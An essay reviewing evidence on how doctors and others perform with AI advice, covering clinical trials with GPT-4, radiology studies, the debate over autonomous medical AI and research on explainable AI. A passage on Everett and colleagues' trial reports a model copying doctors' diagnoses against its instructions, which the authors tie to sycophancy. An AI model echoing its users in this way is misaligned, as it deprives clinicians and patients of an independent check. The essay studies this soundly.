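A human-AI pair's poor score does not by itself show that the person used the AI's advice badly. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) argues that an experiment can support this conclusion only if a perfectly rational participant could have worked out the best choice from the information provided. Participants therefore need to know how likely each outcome is, given what they see, and how the researchers will score each choice. A person who takes an umbrella because the forecast gives a high chance of rain has decided well even if the day stays dry, so researchers who count the choice as an error are measuring luck rather than the quality of the decision.

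Hullman and colleagues work through an imaginary experiment on booking flights. An AI that is right 80% of the time predicts whether each of 20 flights will be delayed, and gives its confidence. Participants start with $10 and lose 50 cents whenever they book a delayed flight or turn down a punctual one. Those who also see an explanation of each prediction follow wrong predictions more often. The imagined researchers conclude that explanations make people rely too much on the AI.

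But nobody told the participants how often flights are delayed. The confidence figure did not make up for this, because it gave the AI's chance of being right about a flight with those features, regardless of which answer the AI had given. Even a perfect reasoner could not have identified the best choice, so the researchers cannot say that the participants fell short of it. The researchers could fix the design by stating the chance that each particular prediction is right, or by first showing participants a sample of past flights with the AI's predictions and the true outcomes.

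The scoring matters just as much. In another version of the example, booking a flight scores 0.5 if it is on time and −1 if it is delayed, while turning it down scores −0.5 if it is on time and 0.8 if it is delayed. Booking is then the better choice only if the chance of a delay is below about 36%. Someone who puts the chance at 40% should turn the flight down, although it will probably be on time. A participant who did not know the scoring would reasonably book it.

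Hullman and colleagues examined 46 recent studies of decisions made with AI. In 39, the researchers concluded that people's decisions were flawed in some way, but only 10 of those 39 studies gave participants enough information in even one condition. The proportion may differ among Vaccaro and colleagues' 106 experiments, which were a separate sample.

The objection is about why pairs do badly and doesn't change their scores. A pair that scores 69% when the AI alone scores 73% has done worse on that measure, whatever the participants knew. But better-informed participants might have done better, so it is risky to treat the pooled loss as a fixed limit of human judgement. Doctors know far more about the task than the participants did, but they may have no better idea of how often the AI is wrong. A doctor who would accept several false alarms to avoid one missed cancer will also look inaccurate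 in any experiment that counts all errors equally.

### Syntheses of clinical studies

Vaccaro and colleagues' participants included doctors, students and people recruited online. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 studies from clinical settings only. It similarly found that medical AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that the pair rarely outperforms both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones, as one would expect if the AI had more to add to weaker performers. Clinicians also gained more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they judged the case first, possibly because people are slower to give up an answer they have already committed to. That reluctance would reduce the gain when the AI is usually right, but might protect clinicians when it is wrong.

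For large language models, the pooled evidence is very thin. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched for studies up to June 2025 and found ten that qualified. These mainly compared clinicians using a model with clinicians working alone, which tests augmentation. Only two could be pooled on diagnostic accuracy. Clinicians with a model were right 1.59 times as often, but the confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, which is compatible with both severe harm and very large benefit.

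Two studies that scored diagnosis and management together showed a gain of 4.9 percentage points (interval 0.7 to 9.1). However, the prediction interval, the range where the result of a similar new study would be expected to fall, ran from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. Three studies of working time showed no overall saving. Clinical notes improved in quality, but factual error rates stayed at about 26% to 36%. In studies that also measured the model alone, the human-AI pair did not always beat it.

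A review of skin cancer diagnosis seems much more favourable to human-AI partnership. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, 2026) included only prospective studies, which collect and assess cases as patients come in instead of using old images. It covered 11 studies with more than 2,500 patients. Dermatologists alone had an average sensitivity of 78.6% and specificity of about 75%, and AI alone had 80.9% and 75.6%. Dermatologists with AI did best, with a reported sensitivity of 91.9% and specificity of 83.7%.

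The figures for the pair, however, come from a single study, which Winkler and colleagues published in 2023, while the other averages draw on nine studies of dermatologists and five of AI. Comparing one study with an average of others mixes the effect of the AI with differences in patients and doctors. Fortunately, Winkler and colleagues measured all three arrangements on the same 228 skin lesions, with 22 dermatologists taking part:

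| Arrangement | Melanomas detected (of 38) | Other lesions cleared (of 190) | Correct decisions (of 228) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists alone | 32 | 137 | 169 |
| AI alone | 31 | 169 | 200 |
| Dermatologists with AI | 38 | 159 | 197 |

The pair found every melanoma, so its sensitivity was 100%. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues report a sensitivity of 91.9%, but that figure is the balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity.

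Whether this is synergy depends on the measure. The AI alone made slightly more correct decisions, but the pair had much higher balanced accuracy, at 91.9% against 85.3%. The pair found seven more melanomas than the AI alone and raised ten more false alarms. Most patients would presumably accept ten unnecessary biopsies to avoid seven missed melanomas. The referee thought an average would hide this kind of benefit. But there were only 38 melanomas, and a pair that missed one in 20 on average would still have about a one-in-seven chance of finding them all.

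An earlier study of the same disease had the opposite result. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy* (2020), a web-based survey, dermatologists classified images of skin lesions, first alone and then with an AI's answers. Their accuracy rose from 65.0% to 73.6%, but the AI alone scored 81.9%, with higher sensitivity and specificity than the pair. The AI outperformed dermatologists by much more in this survey than in Winkler and colleagues' clinic, where dermatologists alone detected one more melanoma than the AI. Doctors in a clinic can also examine and question the patient, while those in the survey had little more than an image. Either difference could explain why the pair did better in the clinic, but the two studies do not show which.

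Much of the apparent disagreement between the syntheses comes from what they compared. Vaccaro and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both found that AI usually improves people's performance and that pairs usually fall short of synergy. Wang and colleagues mostly tested the first, easier claim and had too few studies to settle even that. The melanoma review's favourable result for the pair depends on one study. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a survey of 140 studies published between 2015 and October 2025, found that most reported benefits for human-AI teams. It also found that researchers defined effectiveness inconsistently and usually measured it by short-term task scores, seldom by patient outcomes.

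## Experiments with doctors who consult AI

The pooled averages mix doctors with students and people recruited online, so they may not describe how a trained professional uses AI. Researchers have mainly tested radiologists reading scans alongside an AI's prediction, and general physicians working through written cases with a large language model, an AI system that is trained on text and answers questions in ordinary language. In nearly all of these experiments, the AI gave advice and the doctor made the final decision.

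### How radiologists weigh a prediction

Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked professional radiologists to read past chest X-rays, sometimes with only the image and sometimes also with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI used only the image. The radiologists gave a probability for each possible finding instead of a plain yes or no, which let the researchers calculate how much each piece of information changed their estimates. Because the AI's own predictions were available for every case, the experiment measured radiologists alone, the AI alone, and the two together.

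The AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists, so most of them would have improved by copying it. However, seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average, while seeing the clinical history did. The predictions improved accuracy when they were confident and reduced it when they were uncertain. Radiologists also took longer when they saw the predictions.

Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' answers with those of an ideal reasoner who combines evidence by Bayes' theorem, and found two errors. Radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own, and they ignored the overlap between the two, which is the correlation neglect that Amin and colleagues modelled. The log-odds formula from earlier shows how much the first error can matter. Suppose that half of similar patients have a condition, that a radiologist puts the chance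 at 30% and the AI at 80%, and that their evidence is independent. The formula gives a combined chance of 63%. A radiologist who halved the AI's log-odds would arrive at 46% and wrongly conclude that the condition is more likely absent than present.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, it is best to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI advice. They based this conclusion on calculations from the experiment's data and did not test the arrangement in a hospital.

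Chen and colleagues (2025) found a similar reluctance to follow AI in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, a smaller experiment in which eight radiologists diagnosed prostate cancer from MRI scans. With the AI's prediction they were right 63.2% of the time, which was better than they did unaided but worse than the AI alone, at 69.3%. In one round, the radiologists committed to a diagnosis before seeing the prediction. Before a later round, the researchers told them how accurate they had been with and without the AI, and how accurate the AI had been alone, and then showed them the prediction from the start. The radiologists now knew that the AI was better on average, but not which of its predictions to reject. They followed it more often, but their accuracy did not improve significantly.

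Chen and colleagues found that the majority answer of the AI-assisted radiologists was right on 73.3% of scans, a higher share than the AI got right alone. A vote among people who each do worse than the AI can beat it if they make different mistakes. The others usually outvote a radiologist who wrongly overrules the AI, and the vote corrects a mistake by the AI when several radiologists notice it. But the lead over the AI is small for an experiment of this size and may be due to chance. The method also requires several radiologists to read every scan, which few hospitals could afford.

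### Three trials with GPT-4

Three randomised trials by overlapping groups of American researchers gave physicians written cases based on real patients. Some could consult GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI, and others had only ordinary resources such as search engines and medical reference sites. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested diagnosis. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025) tested management, meaning decisions about what to do for the patient, such as which tests and treatments to order. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, returned to diagnosis with a customised version of GPT-4. All three studies also scored the model alone:

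| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (50 doctors) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Management trial (92 doctors) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Everett and colleagues (70 doctors) | 75% | 85% if the AI answered first, 82% if the doctor did | 87% to 90% |

The figures from Goh and colleagues are medians, and most of the others are averages. The score for GPT-4 alone is a range because Everett and colleagues give slightly different scores in different parts of their article.

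These percentages are scores for written answers, not the share of patients diagnosed correctly. The two diagnostic trials used the same six cases and the same 19-point marking scheme, in which only four points were for the final diagnosis and next steps. The other 15 were for plausible alternative diagnoses and the findings for and against each one, so an answer could score well even if its final diagnosis was wrong. The markers did not know which answers came from GPT-4, but this kind of scheme still favours thorough, well-organised writing, which language models produce easily.

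#### Access to the model

In Goh and colleagues' trial, half of the 50 doctors could use GPT-4 through its ordinary chat interface. They scored 2 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, but the confidence interval ran from −4 to 8, so the trial didn't establish that GPT-4 helped the doctors or rule out a useful benefit. Their odds of a correct final diagnosis were 1.4 times as high, but that estimate was also compatible with no effect. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, with a wide interval (2 to 30) because the model answered each of the six cases only three times.

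Doctors with access to the model scored 76%, while the model alone scored 92%. The doctors did not necessarily see the answers that earned the 92%. Goh and colleagues had refined the prompt they gave the model, and they supplied it with each case in full. The doctors received no training in writing prompts and typed whatever they liked. A doctor who asked only about a drug's side effects, for example, would not have seen the model's diagnosis. The gap in scores may therefore reflect doctors not getting the model's best answer, not accepting it, or both. Better software might fix the first problem without any change in the doctors' judgement.

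#### Deciding what to do next

Management is harder to mark than diagnosis because there may be no single right answer. The report of the management trial gives the example of a 2 cm nodule found by chance in a patient's lung. An immediate biopsy might be best for someone unlikely to return to hospital, and repeated scans for someone with a short life expectancy. The 92 doctors received each of five cases in stages and had to adjust their plans as new information arrived.

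In the trial, doctors with GPT-4 clearly outscored those without it, by 6.5 points after statistical adjustment (interval 2.7 to 10.2). The trial did not settle whether doctors with GPT-4 did better or worse than GPT-4 alone, because the difference was less than a point and the interval ran from about −7 to 9. It also did not firmly establish that GPT-4 alone was better than unaided doctors, because the interval for the model's 7.3-point lead just included zero.

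Some of the doctors' gain may reflect longer answers. The marking scheme gave credit for correct suggestions and took nothing off for wrong ones, so a doctor could gain by writing more. After adjustment for length, the gain fell from 6.5 points to 3.7, which was still statistically significant. This adjustment may remove too much, because an AI can help by reminding a doctor of something worth adding. The researchers judged that 7.7% of the answers written with GPT-4 could cause severe harm, compared with 7.5% of those written without it. The model seems to have helped doctors think of more good actions without making them less likely to propose a dangerous one. Doctors who used it also spent about two minutes longer on each case.

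#### A synthesis of two opinions

Everett and colleagues tried to make sure that doctors saw the model's full opinion. They gave GPT-4 detailed instructions for working with a doctor, without retraining it, and the doctor pasted in the whole case. In one arm of the trial, doctors read the model's analysis before writing their own. In the other, they wrote their answers first, pasted them in with the case, and then kept or revised them. The model also combined the two opinions in a table showing who had proposed each diagnosis and the main evidence for and against it. Doctors who read the model's analysis first could choose whether to view the table. When doctors answered first, the model failed to show it in 10% of cases. Doctors could question the model about any of its output before giving their final answers.

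Doctors in both arms scored higher than doctors without AI, by 9.9 points when the AI went first (interval 4.7 to 15) and by 6.8 when the doctor did (4.0 to 9.6). On the four points for the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who had answered first improved in 52 cases after consulting the AI and got worse in 12. Neither arm differed significantly from GPT-4 alone, but this is weak evidence that doctors with AI and the model alone were equally good. The researchers scored only 30 answers from the model and had designed the trial to detect a difference of about 10 points between the two arms, so it could easily have missed smaller differences.

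The trial gives stronger evidence of augmentation than of its cause. Everett and colleagues credit their design, noting that unaided doctors and GPT-4 alone had each scored about the same in the 2024 trial as in theirs, yet ordinary access to the model had barely helped. However, the new trial had no comparison group using GPT-4 without the synthesis. Its doctors were also more familiar with such tools. Six of the 70 had never used one, compared with five of the 25 given GPT-4 in the 2024 trial. Having to paste in the full case may also have made a large difference.

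The 75% baseline for doctors without AI came from the first answers of those who later received the AI's opinion, so their improvement includes anything they would have gained from taking a second look at the case on their own. A second look cannot explain the whole result, because the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first were a different group with no earlier answers to revise, and they gained more.

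#### When the AI copies the doctor

People often anchor on the first opinion they hear, and Everett and colleagues expected some doctors to anchor on the AI. They also found signs that the AI anchored on the doctors. In a sample of 58 cases, they checked whether the model's list of diagnoses, which was meant to be independent, included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses. It did in 48% of cases where the model had received the doctor's answers first, compared with 3% where the model had answered first. The instructions had told the model to disregard the doctor's answers when forming its own opinion. Everett and colleagues connect the result with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, which can arise when developers train models on human ratings that favour agreeable answers.

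An AI that copies the doctor is less useful as a second opinion because it is more likely to repeat the doctor's errors. A doctor who is wrong may also mistake the AI's agreement for independent confirmation. A program could avoid this by generating the AI's opinion in a separate session, before the AI receives the doctor's answers.

The trial's original plan did not include this comparison. The 3% figure is puzzling because doctors who had just read five diagnoses from the AI might be expected to borrow several of them, but almost none gave three that were all on its list. If these doctors anchored on the AI, this measure did not detect it.

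At least 96% of doctors in each arm said the AI's recommendations increased their confidence in their list of diagnoses. This does not show that they could recognise bad advice. None of the three trials deliberately put errors in the AI's answers, although a separate trial of over-trust has done so.

### Newer models

The three trials ran between November 2023 and January 2025, and their results for GPT-4 alone are weak evidence of how a current model would score. Brodeur and colleagues (2026) tested a later system, OpenAI's o1-preview, in a study published in *Science*. It is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* describes the part of the study based on 76 real cases from a Boston emergency department. Working from notes made when the patients arrived, the model gave the exact diagnosis or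 a very close one in 67% of cases, compared with 55% and 50% for two experienced doctors.

These figures compare doctors working alone with the AI working alone, so they don't show how doctors would do with the AI's help. The doctors also worked from written notes, whereas a doctor in an emergency department can see how ill the patient looks. The comparison included only two doctors, so it is hard to know how a typical emergency physician would have done. Even so, the result makes it difficult to dismiss the earlier findings as a product of carefully edited cases, because these notes were the kind that a nurse writes at the start of a visit, before anyone has worked out which facts matter.

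Brodeur and colleagues also gave o1-preview the five cases from the management trial, and it scored about twice as high as GPT-4 had. On those cases, GPT-4 had been roughly level with the doctors who used it. Doctors might well gain more from o1-preview than the doctors in 2024 gained from GPT-4. But synergy would be harder to achieve, because there would be far fewer points on which the doctor was right and the model was wrong. The o1-preview model dates from 2024 and is well behind current systems, and no comparable trial has measured what doctors add to those systems.

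### Combining diagnoses by calculation

Most of the doctors in the language-model trials did no better than the AI alone, but they may still have known things the AI didn't. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, looked for such knowledge by combining diagnoses that doctors and AI had made separately. They used 40,762 ranked lists of possible diagnoses that physicians had given for 2,133 written cases, along with lists for the same cases from five large language models. A program matched different names for the same disease, gave more credit to diagnoses near the top of a list, and added up the results.

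Groups containing both physicians and models were more accurate than single physicians, groups of physicians, single models or groups of models. Zöller and colleagues attribute this to physicians and models making different errors. Although the physicians were less accurate overall, they had often listed the right diagnosis when the models missed it, so including their lists improved the result.

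The contrast with the trials fits the theory of combining answers. A formula can weight each source by its past accuracy, without favoring a first opinion. The physicians and models in Zöller and colleagues' study could not influence each other, so their errors did not become more alike. In a conversation, a doctor may dismiss the AI, defer to it, or, as Everett and colleagues found, lead it to repeat the doctor's view. Some knowledge that could have improved the answer is then lost.

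Calculation works only on cases that someone has already written up, and it needs several opinions on each case for the physicians' random errors to cancel out. It produces a ranked list of diagnoses but not a plan for the patient. It is not yet known whether physicians would still improve a group of today's stronger models.

### The argument for removing the doctor

In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argued in *JAMA* that doctors may soon be holding AI back. Their essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, disputes the view of Robert Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco. Wachter had written that doctors aided by AI would provide the best care and that AI-only care would be medicine's "economy class".

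The essay argues that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five cognitive tasks: gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. It also argues that where AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it is better than the two together, so a doctor who corrects the AI tends to make its results worse. The gap should widen as AI improves and as doctors who rely on it lose skill. The essay concludes that superior autonomous AI will probably be ready for some medical workflows, and maybe many, by 2030.

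#### Is AI better than the unaided doctor?

The evidence is strong for diagnosis from written cases. Goh and colleagues found a large advantage for GPT-4 in 2023, and Brodeur and colleagues found one for a newer model on real emergency cases. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* reports a further 2026 study, in which the autonomous system MIRA reached 87.8% accuracy on 311 cases with simulated health records, compared with 78.1% for physicians.

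Some of the essay's other comparisons are biased in the AI's favor. According to Medical Economics, the essay cites a Microsoft system that reached the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians on 56 difficult cases. The physicians had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet, so the study did not measure how well they do in normal practice. By the essay's own account, most of its evidence comes from simulations, and a few recent studies found physicians equal to AI or better, including on cases with atypical features.

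In a reply published in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), Emanuel and Baker-Butler quote Wachter as agreeing that AI will often outperform doctors when given a curated set of facts, and that doctors may sometimes get in the way. But he doubted whether AI could obtain those facts from a patient. He pointed to an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed much less accurately when members of the public described a case to it than when it received the written case.

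Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that the people in that study were relaying someone else's symptoms. A participant might read that a patient had the worst headache of their life and tell the AI only that the headache was bad. Emanuel and Baker-Butler instead cite a study of AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text. Expert physicians rated its questioning about the main complaint favourably in 97% of consultations, compared with 50% for human doctors. But the patients were actors who had learned a case and could describe it consistently. Neither study settles how well AI can question real patients, who know their own symptoms better than the Oxford participants did but may describe them less clearly than an actor. Wachter now says he expects AI to master this task eventually.

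#### Does adding a doctor make AI worse?

The trials give this claim less support than the claim that AI outperforms unaided doctors. It fits the results of Goh and colleagues, whose doctors did far worse than the model they were using, and Chen and colleagues' results for individual radiologists. It also fits the average that Vaccaro and colleagues found for tasks on which AI outperformed the human. But the management trial and Everett and colleagues' trial found no significant difference between GPT-4 alone and doctors using it. Both results are compatible with a modest loss from adding the doctor, and the management trial's result is also compatible with a modest gain. The loss seen in 2024 may therefore have depended largely on how doctors used a chat window.

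Zöller and colleagues' study is harder to reconcile with the essay's general claim, because its models were more accurate than most physicians and adding physicians still improved accuracy. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that a single doctor who reads advice from a more accurate AI and then decides usually does no better than the AI, and sometimes does much worse. Other ways of using the doctor's knowledge may still do better than the AI alone.

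Emanuel and Baker-Butler's most relevant evidence comes from 461 visits by real patients. An AI interviewed each patient online and recommended treatment, and a physician with access to its recommendations then saw the patient and decided. Experts rated the AI's recommendations higher than the physicians'. This doesn't establish that the physicians made the result worse, because, as Zeltzer and colleagues note in the published study, the experts knew which recommendations were the AI's, and nobody knew whether the physicians had viewed them. If the physicians never read the AI's advice, they were effectively working alone, and the study shows only that the AI was rated above unaided physicians.

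#### Would patients be healthier?

Sumant Ranji, a physician, raises a different objection in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, that improving the steps of care may not make patients healthier. He points out that efforts to improve hospital quality often improved measurable steps without improving patients' health. Most studies of medical AI also measure steps, such as whether the diagnosis was correct or the treatment followed guidelines. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics in which a language model improved the recording of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failure.

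This is a good reason to doubt that higher scores on written cases mean better care, and it applies to every GPT-4 trial described here. However, it does not favour doctors over AI. The Kenyan trial tested clinicians with AI support, so its disappointing result is a failure of augmentation and provides no direct evidence about AI working alone. It also remains unproven that patients' health benefits when doctors revise an AI's decisions.

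The essay cites one randomised trial closer to what Ranji asks for. Patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for those receiving standard care from physicians. Adjusting insulin is a narrow task guided by frequent, objective measurements. The trial shows that a machine can outperform ordinary care on such a task, but diagnosing an unexplained illness offers much less feedback.

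#### What else a doctor does

Wachter still disagrees about the parts of a doctor's job that none of these trials scored. TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina* describes how he compares doctors to doormen, whom people expected automatic doors to replace. Doormen in expensive buildings kept their jobs because they also collect parcels, feed pets and listen to complaints. Doctors similarly break bad news and help patients choose between treatments. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that keeping a less accurate decision-maker might cause deaths, whereas keeping a doorman does not. Their answer is persuasive only if the same person must both choose the treatment and explain it. A clinic could let an AI choose and employ a doctor to explain, and the doctor's skill at explaining would then be no reason to let the doctor overrule the AI.

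The American Medical Association rejects the idea of care without a physician. In *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Axios, 2026), its chief executive, John Whyte, said that physicians "have to be in the loop" and questioned whether performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine at all. That may be a fair point about the word "medicine", but it doesn't settle who should make the diagnosis. More usefully, according to TecnoAndroid, he objected that many of the studies were simulations, that they were not blinded, and that not all supported the essay's thesis.

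Both sides have interests in the outcome. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online medical company that uses AI, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. Sharma, in *Insights from Anjana Sharma, MD, MAS, on healthcare, AI, ethics, and thought pieces*, asks whether this is the strongest possible conflict of interest. The American Medical Association represents the profession whose work is at stake. These interests are a reason to check how each side selected its evidence, and the Khoslas did choose some comparisons in which doctors had to work without their usual resources. The interests do not change the results of the randomised trials, which other researchers conducted, though Eric Horvitz, who was on the teams for both diagnostic trials, works for Microsoft.

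Emanuel and Wachter disagree in their exchange, but earlier in 2026 they joined Alon Bergman in proposing that regulators license autonomous clinical AI much as they license doctors, according to Axios' *Future of Health Care*. A licensing test could measure how an AI performs alone, but deciding whether to add a doctor would require a trial that randomly assigns real patients to the AI alone or to a doctor using the same AI, and then follows their health. Few researchers have run such a trial. According to Medical Economics, rules on liability, regulation and payment currently limit these trials by making it hard to treat patients with AI alone.

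## Experiments on showing the machine's reasoning

In most of the trials with doctors, the AI offered an answer and the doctor decided whether to follow it. Designers of "explainable AI" hope that people will decide better if the system also gives an explanation, meaning any information about why it gave that answer. A system can show how confident it is, the evidence behind an answer (such as the part of a scan that most influenced it), reasons in words, or the kinds of cases it tends to get wrong.

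How a system invites correction is a separate design choice from whether it shows its reasoning. A system can ask for the person's own answer before revealing the machine's, alert the person only when the two answers disagree, or withhold every output until a person approves it. It can do any of these without explaining its output, and it can also give detailed reasons without prompting anyone to question them. Everett and colleagues' table of competing diagnoses both showed the machine's reasoning and invited correction.

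### Checking and persuading

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, argue that explanations are useful because they let people check an answer against what they already know. For example, a radiologist who sees that a program's cancer warning rests on a surgical clip can dismiss the warning. Senoner and colleagues report that explanations improved performance.

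The rival view is that explanations persuade people whether or not the AI's answer is right. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people rarely make the effort to examine each explanation. Instead, people form a general impression of how competent the AI is, and the mere presence of explanations can improve that impression.

Both views predict that explanations will help when the machine is right, so they can be distinguished only in cases where it is wrong. Favourable studies that leave out such cases therefore cannot show which view is correct. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for instance, tested only cases in which the advice was correct, a limitation its authors acknowledge.

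Overall accuracy can also hide how differently explanations affect people when the AI is right and when it is wrong. Suppose an AI is right in 84% of cases, and its explanations raise people's accuracy by 2 percentage points in those cases and lower it by 10 points in the rest. The overall change is 0.84 × 2 − 0.16 × 10, or about a tenth of a point. Researchers who looked only at the total would conclude that the explanations had no effect, even though the explanations had made the AI's errors harder to catch.

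### An AI no better than its users

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) observed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in nearly all earlier studies favouring explanations, the AI alone had outperformed the person and AI working together. Explanations may therefore have raised the joint scores simply by making people follow the AI more often. To test whether explanations help people judge the AI, they chose questions on which it was about as accurate as its users.

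People recruited online either judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. About 100 people took part in each condition. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that supported the AI's answer, and in some conditions also those that supported the opposite answer. For the logic questions, it was a short written argument. Participants learned the correct answer after each question and earned a bonus for high accuracy. For the reviews, the accuracy required was set too high to reach by copying the AI.

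On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, a case of synergy. When they also saw highlighted words, they were right 88% of the time. The other two tasks also showed synergy, and again explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. Explanations also didn't help when one of the researchers, rather than the software, chose the highlighted passages.

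The totals hid opposite effects on the beer reviews and the logic questions. Explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as the persuasion view predicts. But on the book reviews that the AI got wrong, people shown an explanation did about 5% better than people shown only the AI's confidence. Most people working alone had judged those reviews correctly. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw the AI make obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less. This is a guess made after the fact, but it fits the idea that an explanation helps people catch an error mainly when they could have caught it without one.

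Participants' opinions of an explanation were a poor guide to whether it made them more accurate. On the beer reviews, 70% of those shown the hand-picked passages called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, but the first group was no more accurate.

### Clinicians and a biased AI

Doctors might make better use of explanations than people judging beer reviews, a task that takes no training. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They were right 73.0% of the time without AI. They then saw three cases with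 predictions from an ordinary AI and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. Half of the clinicians also saw image explanations.

| Change in accuracy from 73.0% | Predictions only | Predictions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AI | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The ordinary AI helped clinicians slightly, but the biased one harmed their performance several times as much. Explanations recovered only 2.3 points of the loss, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. Because the interval includes zero, a modest benefit is possible but not established, and a full recovery is very unlikely. All these comparisons are with unaided clinicians, so they do not test whether clinicians using the AI outperformed the AI alone.

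According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations openly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who worked out what the highlighting meant had good reason to reject the prediction. But a highlighted area shows only where something influenced the AI's prediction, so the clinician has to infer what that was and whether it makes sense.

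Other studies of health professionals have also found that explanations add little to the prediction itself. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% when the AI also highlighted the parts of the image behind its prediction. The last increase was not statistically significant. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes a study of nurses sorting emergencies from other cases. The most misleading predictions made performance 96% to 120% worse than without AI, and adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference. Combining the nurses with the algorithm had seemed promising because nurses working alone easily handled many of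 the cases that were difficult for the algorithm.

An incorrect explanation can do harm even when the AI's advice is correct. *Don't be Fooled* (2024) reports an experiment with 160 people in which correct AI advice came with incorrect explanations. Participants picked up the faulty reasoning, which lowered the human-AI team's performance and left them worse at the task when they later worked without the AI. A trainee who learns from a diagnostic system might therefore pick up faulty reasoning even when the system's diagnoses are correct.

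### Thinking before seeing the advice

If people don't examine explanations because doing so takes effort, a designer can try to make them think by using what psychologists call cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces these to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and the rule that a doctor must consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

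Buçinca and colleagues tested three think-first designs with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a replacement low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the photographs. In the ordinary conditions, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately, sometimes with a confidence figure. In the think-first conditions, participants had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it.

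| Correct ingredient identified | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Think-first designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Photographs the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people who thought first were right about three times as often as those who saw the explanation immediately, but still much less often than people with no AI. The three designs did not differ significantly.

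Thinking first helped people when the AI was wrong but did not significantly improve their accuracy overall. A rough calculation from the averages in the table suggests why. On photographs the AI got right, the think-first groups identified the ingredient about 67% of the time, compared with about 72% for those who saw the advice at once. Making people more independent seems to have protected them from bad advice but also led them to miss some good advice. A hospital that mainly fears rare, disastrous AI errors might accept that trade-off. Both groups also did worse than the AI's 75%, so there was augmentation but no synergy.

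People liked these designs less. Trust in the AI and willingness to use it frequently were both associated with worse performance when the AI was wrong. The designs also helped some people more than others. On the stricter measure, which required choosing both the right ingredient and the best replacement, only participants who said they enjoyed demanding mental work improved significantly when the AI was wrong.

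A gentler option is to interrupt only when necessary. *AI‑augmented decision‑making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues) compared advice that was always visible, advice that people requested, and advice that appeared only when it contradicted the person's first answer. With the last design, people don't have to read confirmations, but every message they see means they may be wrong, which could push an unsure person towards the machine's answer.

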